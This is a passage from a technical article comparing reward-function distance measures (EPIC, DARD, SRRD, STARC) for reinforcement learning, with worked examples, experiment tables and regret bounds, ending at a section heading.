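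One of these lemmas states that canonical rewards have a mean of zero. With other coverage distributions the mean can differ from zero, but subtracting it fixes this, since a constant shift is a form of shaping. The proof fails at the step that limits the canonical reward to four times the size of R. If R is measured only on the nine possible transitions, its size does not reflect its values on the other 18, which still affect the canonical reward through the averages.

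The bound can then be wrong, as a small change to the slide shows. If both the true reward and the faulty one give an extra 1,000 for the impossible jump from position 0 to position 2, neither changes on any transition the gripper can make, so a gripper trained on the faulty reward still has a regret of 9. But canonicalisation now adds the same very large shaping term to both rewards, and the difference between them is tiny relative to that term. The EPIC distance falls from 0.87 to 0.0026, and the formula with the factor 831 gives an upper bound on the regret of about 2.2.

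One remedy is to use equal weights on all 27 combinations in both steps. This raises K to 27 and the bound for the original slide to about 2,494 times D, so D must be below 0.0036. The other remedy is to use the bound with σ, which needs no assumption about how the coverage relates to D_S and D_A. In the example with the jump, σ is about 150 and the bound is 140, which is uninformative but correct.

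The independence that the lemmas assume is also missing from the set-ups that Gleave and colleagues recommend and use. They advise leaving unlikely and impossible transitions out of the coverage, because this lowers K. Their grid example uses only possible transitions for the correlation and independent states for canonicalisation. In their other experiments, the coverage comes from runs of a policy, and D_S and D_A are the frequencies of states and actions in those runs. The question of how much weight a distance should give to impossible transitions led to DARD.

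### Continuous states and actions

The finite theorem fails in continuous state spaces, which most robots have because their positions and velocities are continuous. An optimal policy may follow a single curve through the state space, and a smooth coverage distribution assigns that curve probability zero. Changing the reward along the curve can therefore cause any amount of regret without changing the EPIC distance.

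Gleave and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the rewards are Lipschitz, which means that the reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two transitions. An error on the curve then has to extend to its surroundings, where the coverage can detect it. Instead of K, their bound uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. They relax it so that each region of the coverage may count up to α times, with α at least 1. If B(t) is the larger of the relaxed distances between the coverage and the transitions that the two optimal policies make at time t, the regret is at most

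16‖R‖₂ (αD/(1 − γ) + L Σ γᵗB(t))

where the sum runs over all times t. A larger α makes B(t) smaller, so the engineer can trade one part of the bound against the other.

The proof applies the constant L to the standardised rewards, so an engineer should measure it on those. The formula can't hold with L as a property of the original rewards, because multiplying both rewards by 0.01 reduces the regret by a factor of 100 but reduces ‖R‖₂L by a factor of 10,000.

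The part of the bound with B(t) does not shrink as D approaches zero. However, Gleave and colleagues prove separately that the regret does go to zero with D if the set of transitions is bounded, the coverage density is everywhere above some positive minimum, and the policies do not concentrate on single points. Under these conditions, two rewards at distance zero have the same best policies. The result gives no rate, so it doesn't help decide how small D needs to be. Whether a useful coverage constant exists for a physical robot depends on the robot's dynamics.

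### Two simpler distances and the PointMass test

Nobody had published a distance between rewards, so Gleave and colleagues built two alternatives to compare with EPIC. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. It takes little compute and is easy to implement, and shaping doesn't affect it if all episodes start in the same state and never end. If the starting state varies, shaping adds different amounts to episodes with different starts. Shaping any two rewards with the same very large potential at one starting state then makes them look alike, and using opposite potentials makes them look like opposites.

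Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches all scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other. It then divides the distance between them by the distance that a reward of zero would have. Scaling or shaping either reward does not change the result, but NPEC is not symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric. Outside small problems, the search requires gradient descent, and the ratio can be too high or too low if the descent stops before it finds the best match.

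In the first comparison, PointMass, a simulated agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. The hand-written rewards included a sparse one, which pays 1 within 0.05 of the origin, a shaped version of it, and the negative distance from the origin. Each came with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. The coverage distribution consisted of runs with random actions. The estimated EPIC distance between equivalent rewards was always below 0.001. For equivalent pairs of a sparse and a shaped reward, NPEC distances reached 0.58 and ERC distances reached 0.56.

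EPIC also does well in the paper's timings for 25 comparisons on PointMass. A quick version with 4,096 samples per batch took 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.02. The full version took just under two hours, and NPEC took more than eight (the main text gives 31 hours for the NPEC results). Training policies on the five rewards with three random seeds each would have taken about four hours.

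EPIC missed a similarity between some rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The rewards were for running or backflipping, each either forwards or backwards. EPIC gave every pair of a running and a backflip reward a distance of about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards, whereas ERC gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction. Two rewards can thus be uncorrelated across individual transitions and still have related returns over an episode, and the return is what the robot optimises.

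### Learned rewards in PointMaze

To test learned rewards, Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models for the PointMaze task on artificial data generated from the true reward. One was trained by regression on reward labels, one from preference comparisons, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one with a reward that depended only on the state and the other with a reward that depended on the state and action. For the adversarial method, they trained five models and kept the one with the best true return, which should have favoured that method.

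They computed the distances with coverage from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with 5% probability at each step. Then they trained new policies on each reward, with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Moving the wall matters because a policy trained in the original maze runs straight into it. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward and the average true return of the new policies. The last row is for a reward that Gleave and colleagues wrote by hand to make the distances fail.

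| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
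| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with small distances produced good policies in both mazes and those with large distances produced bad ones, even though the distances were computed only from data in the original maze. The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards had not revealed the problem.

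The evidence is limited because two rewards were clearly good, two were clearly bad, and none fell in between. Small differences in distance had no clear meaning. In the altered maze, policies trained on the preference reward did better than policies trained on the true reward, which shows how much returns also depend on the training process. Gleave and colleagues filled part of the gap between good and bad rewards by testing partially trained versions of the learned rewards. Throughout reward model training, the distance from the true reward rose and fell with the regret of policies trained on the learned reward.

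This agreement is an empirical finding, not an illustration of the theorem. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600. Even for the regression reward, at a distance of 0.026, the regret bound with α at its minimum of 1 is 42 times the typical size of the reward, plus the term with the Wasserstein distance.

EPIC depended less on the choice of coverage than the alternatives. For each learned reward, the largest and smallest EPIC distances in the table differ by a factor of less than two, and the four rewards are always in the same order. Under NPEC, the state-only adversarial reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage. For ERC, the ratios were 22 and 1.5.

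Deliberately bad coverage did confuse EPIC. In one test, the coverage came from a random policy confined to a square of 0.09 by 0.09 that did not include the goal. The regression reward, the closest of the four to the true reward under random, expert and mixed coverage, then had a distance of 0.71, more than the preference reward with 0.46 and one of the adversarial rewards with 0.56. Another test used a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal, and there the two adversarial rewards changed places. (The paper's text mentions only one change of order, but its figures show both.)

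### The Mirage reward

Mirage, the reward in the last row of the table, is identical to the true reward except near one state, the mirage, where it is higher than at the real goal. The mirage is far from the starting point, on the other side of the wall. A policy trained on Mirage goes there and stays, and its true return is as bad as that of a policy trained on the worst adversarial reward.

Under random coverage, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards, because a random policy rarely gets around the wall. Under expert coverage the distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance of the true reward from itself. ERC and NPEC also placed Mirage close to the true reward under expert coverage. Only the mixture showed a large difference, with an EPIC distance of 0.397, because its expert phases take the agent around the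 wall and its random phases then make the agent stray from the path to the goal.

These small distances are consistent with the regret bound. The policy that is optimal for Mirage spends nearly all its time in a place that random and expert runs almost never reach, so the coverage constant is so large that the bound allows any regret. But the engineer doesn't see the constant, so a distance of 0.017 looks like an excellent result.

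Under random coverage, the one warning sign was the width of Mirage's confidence interval. It ran from 0.0035 to 0.035, because the estimate depended on whether a few of the sampled transitions happened to lie near the mirage. For the four learned rewards, the intervals around the EPIC distances were within 1% of the estimates. Under expert coverage, Mirage's whole interval lay below 0.0001, and nothing in the result would have made an engineer suspicious.

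Broader coverage is not sufficient either. Gleave and colleagues also tried drawing states independently from a normal distribution, which produces many physically impossible transitions. This was by far their least restricted coverage distribution, yet it gave Mirage a distance of 0.00006. Most of the samples were jumps between unrelated states, and almost none fell near the mirage.

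## Using a model of the robot's dynamics: DARD

Computing an EPIC distance requires evaluating both rewards on transitions that the robot cannot make. A hand-written reward usually gives sensible values there, but a learned reward was not trained on such transitions, so its values for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. It proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the robot's dynamics instead of from all states at random. In the paper's tests, DARD was much better than EPIC for evaluating several learned rewards. But it fails when the robot's timesteps are short, and a small DARD distance does not guarantee low regret.

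### An error on an impossible move

Suppose the gripper's learned reward equals the true reward everywhere except on the jump from position 0 to position 2, where it is 10 too high for every action. The gripper cannot make this jump, so every policy has the same return under both rewards. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is still about 0.57, with equal weight on all states and actions for canonicalisation and on the nine possible moves for the correlation.

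The error raises the average reward for leaving position 0 by 10/3. EPIC uses that average as a potential, so the error spreads to every possible move that starts or ends at position 0. The reward for moving from position 1 back to position 0 rises by 0.9 × 10/3 = 3, which is three times the true reward for reaching the goal.

Wulfe and colleagues concede that there is a reason for EPIC to count this difference, because the jump may become possible if the dynamics change. This argument is reasonable for two hand-written rewards, but the value a learned reward assigns to an impossible jump depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, so it is weak evidence of what the designers want.

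### How DARD removes shaping

DARD needs a transition model T, a distribution D_A over actions and a coverage distribution. It replaces a reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S'')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S', A, S'')]

Here A is a random action from D_A, S' is a next state the model predicts from s, and S'' is one it predicts from s'. DARD then compares the two transformed rewards over the coverage distribution, as EPIC does. Wulfe and colleagues choose D_A to cover the possible actions densely, because a policy may try a wide range of them during training.

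The next table shows what shaping with a potential Φ adds to each term. The numbers are for the gripper's move from position 1 to position 2 with Φ = (0, 5, 10). From position 1 the three actions lead to positions 0, 1 and 2, so the average of Φ(S') is 5. From position 2 the three actions lead to positions 1, 2 and 2, so the average of Φ(S'') is 25/3.

| Term of the formula | What Φ adds to it | Move from 1 to 2 |
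|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| γE[R(s', A, S'')] | γ²E[Φ(S'')] − γΦ(s') | 6.75 − 9 = −2.25 |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | −γE[Φ(S')] + Φ(s) | −4.5 + 5 = 0.5 |
| −γE[R(S', A, S'')] | −γ²E[Φ(S'')] + γE[Φ(S')] | −6.75 + 4.5 = −2.25 |

The potential terms cancel in pairs, as they do in EPIC. But EPIC requires S and S' to have the same distribution, while DARD only requires S' and S'' in the last term to have the same distributions as in the two terms before it. The proof doesn't use any property of the transition model T, so shaping cancels even if the model is wrong.

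If the reward depends only on the state the robot reaches, the two terms with S'' cancel. The transformed reward is then the reward for the state the robot reached minus the average reward for the states it could have reached. On the slide, moving from position 1 to position 2 earns 1, and a random action from position 1 earns 1/3 on average, so the transformed reward is 2/3.

### Why the last term leaves the possible moves

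The two middle terms of DARD only use transitions that the model allows, but the last term can use others. It treats S'' as a next state for S', although S'' is a next state for s'. If the robot has just moved from s to s', then S' is another state it could have moved to from s, and it may not be able to get from S' to S'' in one step.

Replacing S'' in the last term with a proper successor of S' would solve this but not remove all of the shaping. For the move from position 1 to position 2, a proper successor of S' has an average potential of 5 instead of 25/3, so the transformed reward would keep 0.81 × (25/3 − 5) = 2.7 of the shaping.

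For the same move on the slide, from 1 to 2, one random action may take the gripper from position 1 to position 0, giving S' = 0, and another may keep it at position 2, giving S'' = 2. The last term then evaluates the jump from 0 to 2. This happens in two out of nine draws, so the error of 10 lowers the transformed reward by 0.9 × 10 × 2/9 = 2. The effect on all moves is as follows:

| Move | True reward, transformed | Learned reward, transformed |
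|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 to 1 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The move to the goal has the highest transformed value under the true reward and nearly the lowest under the learned one. The correlation over the nine combinations of position and action is 0.12, and the DARD distance is about 0.66, which is worse than EPIC's 0.57. When the error is 1 instead of 10, DARD does better than EPIC, with a distance of 0.11 compared with 0.15.

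These figures assume that S' and S'' come from separately drawn actions, as in the algorithm that Wulfe and colleagues describe. Their definition uses the same symbol A in every term, so it could also be read as using one shared action. In that case, the gripper's two hypothetical positions shift together and are never more than one position apart, so the jump from 0 to 2 never occurs and the DARD distance is 0. Some impossible transitions remain even with a shared action. If the gripper stays at position 0 and the shared action is "right", S' and S'' are both position 1, and the last term evaluates a transition in which the gripper takes the action "right" at position 1 but stays there.

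The slide is an unfavourable case for DARD because it is short. On a slide with a hundred positions, EPIC's averages would include jumps of up to 99 positions, while DARD with separate actions would include jumps of at most three. A learned reward is more likely to be roughly right about a jump of three positions, because such a jump resembles moves in the training data.

### Tests on Bouncing Balls and Reacher

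Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, a simplified version of driving in traffic, an agent heads for a random goal while other balls move around it. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target. For each reward, they computed its distance from the true reward, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's true return. They repeated the whole procedure, including data collection and reward learning, with five random seeds.

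Two of the rewards were hand-written. One was a shaped version of the true reward. The other, called Feasibility, equalled the shaped reward on possible transitions and was random noise on all others, much like the faulty jump on the slide. The learned rewards included a regression model trained on values of the shaped reward and a preference model trained on comparisons generated from the true return. A second regression model used shuffled data, which paired each state with actions and next states from elsewhere in the dataset, so that its training data included the kind of transitions that EPIC evaluates. The table gives the results with coverage from random actions.

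| Reward | Balls, DARD | Balls, EPIC | Balls, return | Reacher, DARD | Reacher, EPIC | Reacher, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9.6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
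| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression models are the best evidence that impossible transitions cause EPIC's problem. Policies trained on them perform equally well in Bouncing Balls, but the EPIC distance is 0.690 for the ordinary model and 0.014 for the one with shuffled training data, so an engineer who relied on EPIC would reject the ordinary model even though it is a good reward.

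In Reacher, EPIC puts the preference model slightly closer to the true reward than the regression model, although policies trained on the regression model earn more than twice as much. DARD ranks the two models correctly. EPIC's ranking may be due to chance, because the standard errors of its two distances are 0.004 and 0.011, so its distances are better read as showing no clear difference between the models. With coverage from an expert policy, the EPIC distances are almost the same, at 0.170 and 0.175, while DARD gives 0.251 for the preference model and 0.184 for the regression model.

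DARD's values are much harder to interpret on their own. In Reacher, the regression model has a distance of 0.184 under expert coverage and trains an excellent policy, while the preference model has a distance of 0.064 under random coverage and trains a poor one. In Bouncing Balls, a reward with a distance of 0.110 trains a good policy. An engineer can use DARD to rank rewards on the same coverage in the same task, but no fixed threshold separates good rewards from bad ones.

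The experimental set-up also helped DARD. In Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues included squared distances between positions in s and s' among the reward models' inputs so that impossible jumps would cause problems. In Reacher, they added a bonus for reaching the goal and lengthened the time between states so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards.

In a broader test they drew 128 rewards for Reacher at random, with different weights on the distance to the goal, the size of the actions and the goal bonus. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Much of this pattern came from the sign of the goal bonus, since a policy trained with a negative bonus avoids the goal. A few rewards close to the true one still gave low returns because they were so sparse that the policy needed more training time.

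When the rewards are not learned, DARD has little advantage over EPIC. In the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. These rewards had exact values for every transition, so DARD had no extrapolation error to avoid.

### Learned transition models

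Engineers rarely have an exact transition model of a physical robot, so Wulfe and colleagues also ran DARD with neural networks trained on data from random actions to predict the next state. DARD only needs predictions one step ahead, so errors don't build up as they do when a model simulates a whole run. In most cases the distances barely changed. The regression model's distance in Bouncing Balls went from 0.028 to 0.029, and the preference model's distance in Reacher stayed at about 0.063.

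The exception was Reacher with expert coverage, where the learned transition model lowered the regression model's distance from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference model's from 0.251 to 0.210. The expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, so the reward mostly depends on whether the tip is just inside or just outside the zone that earns the bonus. The transition model predicted movements that were too large, so the predicted states lay clearly outside the zone, where the reward models made few errors.

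This is the more dangerous kind of error because it makes a learned reward look better than it is. Wulfe and colleagues describe a more serious version in which a learned transition model may never predict a collision, since collisions are rare in driving data. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions may then get a distance of zero. The remedy is to include collisions in the coverage distribution. DARD can then detect the difference through the term R(s, a, s'), which uses the recorded transition, even if the transition model never predicts a collision.

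A transition model can also make the opposite error and predict transitions that are impossible for the robot. If two rewards differ only on those transitions, DARD measures a difference that doesn't matter, as EPIC does.

DARD can be hard to compute for robots with many joints because its last term averages over pairs of actions for each transition. With 64 actions in Bouncing Balls (eight values for each of two directions), 100,000 transitions require about 410 million evaluations of the reward. With eight values per joint, an arm with seven joints would have about two million actions and more than four trillion pairs for each transition. An engineer would have to sample actions instead, and Wulfe and colleagues suggest drawing fewer of them for the last term.

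### Why DARD fails at short timesteps

DARD compares each outcome with its neighbours, so it depends on the neighbours having different rewards. Many robots choose an action dozens of times per second and hardly move between choices. If the reward is the negative distance to a goal, all actions lead to almost the same reward. Subtracting the average removes nearly all the signal but leaves most of the learned reward's random error.

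If the errors that remain after the transformation are as large as the true differences between outcomes and independent of them, the correlation is 1/√2 and the distance is 0.38. If the steps are five times as long and the true differences grow in proportion, the distance falls to 0.10 with the same errors.

Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in the PointMaze task, taken from Gleave and colleagues. With coverage from random actions, a regression model had a DARD distance of 0.195 but an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016 and the EPIC distance to 0.006. With expert coverage, the DARD distance fell from 0.480 to 0.048.

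The value of 0.195 may not have been entirely a false alarm. Policies trained on this regression model had an average return of −8.0, compared with −4.7 for the true reward, and Wulfe and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the returns from the EPIC paper. PointMaze also suits EPIC because its true reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. The learned models therefore mostly ignore the next state, so impossible next states do little harm.

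Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD only for tasks where nearby transitions have clearly different rewards in at least some places. An engineer can check this before using DARD by comparing how much the learned reward varies across actions from the same state with its typical error on held-out data.

### Why a small DARD distance does not bound regret

Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. In an appendix to the STARC paper, Skalse and colleagues explain why the proof for EPIC can't simply be adapted. EPIC only adds shaping to a reward, whereas DARD's last term depends on both s and s' in a way that shaping cannot. They say it is therefore unclear whether a reward and DARD's transformed version of it even rank policies the same way.

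On the slide, they do not. A gripper that stays at position 0 and one that moves to position 1 and stays there both have a return of 0 under the true reward. Under the transformed reward, each step spent resting at position 1 gives a reward of −1/3, so the second gripper has a return of −0.9 × (1/3) × 10 = −3, while the first still has 0.

Skalse and colleagues worry that two rewards might be close under DARD and still lead to high regret. One can construct such a pair on the slide, using separately drawn actions and equal weight on the nine possible moves. Let the learned reward be the faulty one, which gives 1 for ending a step at position 1 instead of position 2, on all possible moves. On impossible transitions, let it equal the true reward except in six cases in which the gripper chooses to stay but ends up elsewhere:

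| Impossible transition under "stay" | Learned reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10/3 |
| 0 to 2 | −10/3 |
| 1 to 0 | −7/3 |
| 1 to 2 | −17/3 |
| 2 to 0 | 13/3 |
| 2 to 1 | 23/3 |

The transformed learned reward then equals the transformed true reward on every possible move, so the DARD distance is 0. But a gripper trained on this reward has the maximum normalised regret of 1 when it starts at position 0, so no multiple of the DARD distance bounds the regret on the slide. EPIC cannot fail in this way as long as the coverage includes every possible move, because it only adds shaping. A real network is very unlikely to produce these six values by accident, so the example is little evidence of how often DARD is misleading in practice.

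DARD can also be large even when no policy has any regret. Skalse and colleagues prove this with an environment of three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whatever action it takes. They compare two rewards that are both zero on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, the first rewards one of the two actions and the second rewards the other. All policies have the same return under both rewards, but the DARD distance is positive. With equal weight on all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, it is 0.998.

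That proof needs a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. If the coverage comes from actual runs, as in the experiments of Wulfe and colleagues, both transformed rewards in the cycle are zero and the problem does not arise. But on the slide, the error on the jump still gives a distance of 0.66, even though the coverage contains only possible moves. DARD is therefore not complete, which roughly means that a large distance does not always mean a large regret is possible. STARC distances, which ignore impossible transitions, give zero for the same pair of rewards.

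### Comparing rewards when few transitions are recorded

So far the engineer could evaluate a reward on any transition, even if the result was meaningless. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* deals with the case where the only data are logs of transitions and their rewards. Its example is a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of a starting square, an action and a final square. An agent that can only move to adjacent squares will record fewer than 400 of them, however long it runs.

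EPIC's estimate adds up the recorded rewards but divides by the number of transitions needed for a full average, so missing rewards count as zero and shaping no longer cancels. If the gripper's log contains only the nine possible moves, the EPIC distance between the true reward and its shaped version from the first table is 0.49 instead of 0, hardly better than the 0.55 without canonicalisation.

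The paper proposes the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which replaces DARD's last term with an average over all recorded transitions. These are all possible, but the change leaves some shaping behind, and SRRD adds four terms to cancel it:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)] + γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)]

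S₁ contains the states that can follow s', and S₂ those that can follow s. S₃ contains the starting states of all recorded transitions, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂. Only the last two terms can pair states that do not follow one another. The log usually contains some of the transitions in these terms too, because S₂ is a subset of S₃ and S₁ is a subset of S₄.

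Each added term depends on s or s', but not both. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, as they do on the slide with equal weights, SRRD's transformation is potential-based shaping, so the objection that DARD may change the ranking of policies does not apply to it. The last two terms can still include errors on impossible moves if the reward is defined for them. In the example with the faulty jump, the SRRD distance is about 0.40, which is smaller than the EPIC and DARD distances but well above zero.

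The paper also bounds how much shaping can remain when transitions are missing. Let M and Z be the largest absolute values of the potential and the unshaped reward, respectively. Assuming that the log contains nearly all the transitions in which one state really follows the other, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that SRRD's actual error is smaller. They are also relative to the largest value that the transformed reward could have, which grows with the number of terms. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, which would account for the whole difference between their limits.

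The paper's first experiment compared samples from a reward and its shaped version, so the correct distance was always zero. It used two tasks on a 20 × 20 grid and logs of between 1 and 2,000 runs with random actions. SRRD's distance approached zero with fewer recorded transitions than the distances from DARD and EPIC. When the agent could only move to adjacent squares, the logs covered less than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation without canonicalisation. Because all the pairs were equivalent, this experiment can only show whether a distance wrongly separates equivalent rewards, and a distance that is always zero would have had a perfect score.

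A second experiment also tested whether the distances can tell different rewards apart, by using them to identify which of several agents had produced a set of runs. It compared a reward computed from those runs with rewards from known agents. SRRD was the most accurate distance in 23 of 28 combinations of task and reward type. Its advantage over DARD was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and over EPIC in 22.

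On Robomimic, a task consisting of recorded robot manipulation, SRRD correctly identified 82% to 92% of the agents, depending on the type of reward, compared with 80% to 87% for EPIC and 78% to 86% for the plain correlation. DARD was less accurate than EPIC for all four types of reward. Neither experiment trained new policies on the rewards and measured their returns, so the results are evidence that SRRD can identify similar rewards in sparse logs, but they don't show whether it predicts regret.

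## Bounding regret from above and below: STARC

EPIC's regret bound depends on the size of the true reward, and DARD has no regret bound. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances that bound normalised regret when the dynamics are known. If the STARC distance between the learned and the true reward is small, switching to any policy that the learned reward ranks higher loses at most a small share of the possible return. If the distance is large, some such switch loses a substantial share. Skalse and colleagues prove both statements for every distance in the family, assuming finitely many states and actions. They do not compute the constants that turn a distance into a share of return. On the slide, the constant from their proof is so large that the upper bound is only useful for distances below about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 2.

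### Three steps

The first step is to canonicalise both rewards with a linear function c. This function may change a reward only by shaping and next-state redistribution, and it must give two rewards the same result exactly when these changes can turn one into the other. The transformations in EPIC and DARD don't qualify because they don't remove differences caused by next-state redistribution.

The second step is to normalise each canonical reward by dividing it by its size under any norm, such as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). A canonical reward that is zero everywhere stays unchanged. The third step is to measure the distance between the two results, again with any norm, or with another metric that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between them.

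By the theorem on policy orderings, the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards produce the same ranking of all policies. With L2 norms in both steps, the largest possible distance is 2, reached when the rewards are exact opposites. If the canonical rewards also average zero, the STARC distance is twice the Pearson distance that EPIC uses.

### Value-adjusted levelling

The canonicalisation that Skalse and colleagues recommend for practical use is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

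c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)]

The next state S' is drawn from the transition function T(· | s, a), and V(s) is the expected return from state s under the reward R for a fixed policy π, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for both rewards. The right-hand side doesn't contain s', so the canonical reward depends only on the state and the action. It is the advantage of action a, which is the gain from taking a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

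Redistribution disappears because it preserves the average of R(s, a, S') for every state and action, and V depends only on those averages. Shaping adds γΦ(S') − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V(s) by Φ(s). As a result, −V(s) increases by Φ(s), γV(S') decreases by γΦ(S'), and the shaping cancels.

On the slide, a convenient choice for π is the policy that always stays. Under the true reward, staying is worth (0, 0, 10) at the three positions. Under the shaped reward with Φ = (0, 5, 10) it is worth (0, −5, 0), and under the faulty reward, which gives 1 for ending a step at position 1, it is worth (0, 10, 0). The canonical rewards are:

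| Position and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, right | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, left | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 1, right | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 2, left | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, moving right from position 1 under the shaped reward gives 5 + 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = 10. The true and shaped rewards have the same canonical form, so their distance is 0. The canonical true reward has an L2 norm of √200 ≈ 14.1, and the canonical faulty reward has an L2 norm of √400 = 20. When each is divided by its norm, the L2 distance between them is 1.85.

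An error on the jump from position 0 to position 2 does not affect the STARC distance, because the transition function never produces that jump. The learned reward that is 10 too high there has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, compared with 0.57 for EPIC and 0.66 for DARD. Negating the true reward reverses every sign in its canonical form, so the negated reward has a STARC distance of 2 from the true reward.

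### What VAL needs from the robot

Computing VAL requires next states sampled from the dynamics, but not a formula for their probabilities. An engineer can collect these samples by running the robot or a simulator. VAL also requires V, which a neural network can learn from runs of the fixed policy π. Learning V takes less work than training a policy, because π never changes and the same recorded runs can be used for every reward being compared, although each reward needs its own V.

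*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects to estimating a value function V, because direct comparison of rewards is meant to avoid policy learning and estimating V is also an iterative process, sometimes of comparable complexity. The objection has some merit for a robot with a large state space, where an inaccurate V adds an error that EPIC doesn't have.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that V could come from a different environment, chosen to make V easy to compute. This works for shaping but not for redistribution. If the gripper could jump from position 0 to position 2 in that environment, and the fixed policy made the jump, the error of 10 would enter V and, through V, the canonical rewards of moves the real gripper can make. Two rewards that rank all policies the same way on the real slide would then be a positive distance apart. To keep the guarantee, an engineer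 should compute V with the same dynamics used to average over next states.

### The two bounds

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, with expected returns G₁ and G₂, and let D be the distance between them. A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever G₂(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁),

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max G₁ − min G₁) × D

The left-hand side is the true return lost by changing from π₁ to π₂, a change that training on the learned reward might cause. Dividing this loss by the range max G₁ − min G₁ gives the normalised regret, which soundness limits to at most U × D for every such change.

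A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies G₂(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁) and

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max G₁ − min G₁) × D

The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies are equally good under each reward. U and L may depend on the environment and the discount factor, but not on the rewards. The STARC paper states that all STARC distances are sound (Theorem 1) and complete (Theorem 2).

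Both definitions consider all pairs of policies, which is stricter than considering only optimal policies. For example, the learned reward with a partial credit of 0.5 for ending at position 1 has the correct optimal policy. But a gripper that goes to position 1 and rests there has a learned return of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and a true return of 0. A gripper that waits at position 0 before going to position 2 can also have a learned return of 5, but with a true return of about 4.7. Because the learned returns are equal, imperfect training might replace the second policy with the first and lose 53% of the possible return. The STARC distance of 0.77 between the two rewards reflects this possibility. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong, and suggest weaker ones as future work.

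### Why the upper bound holds

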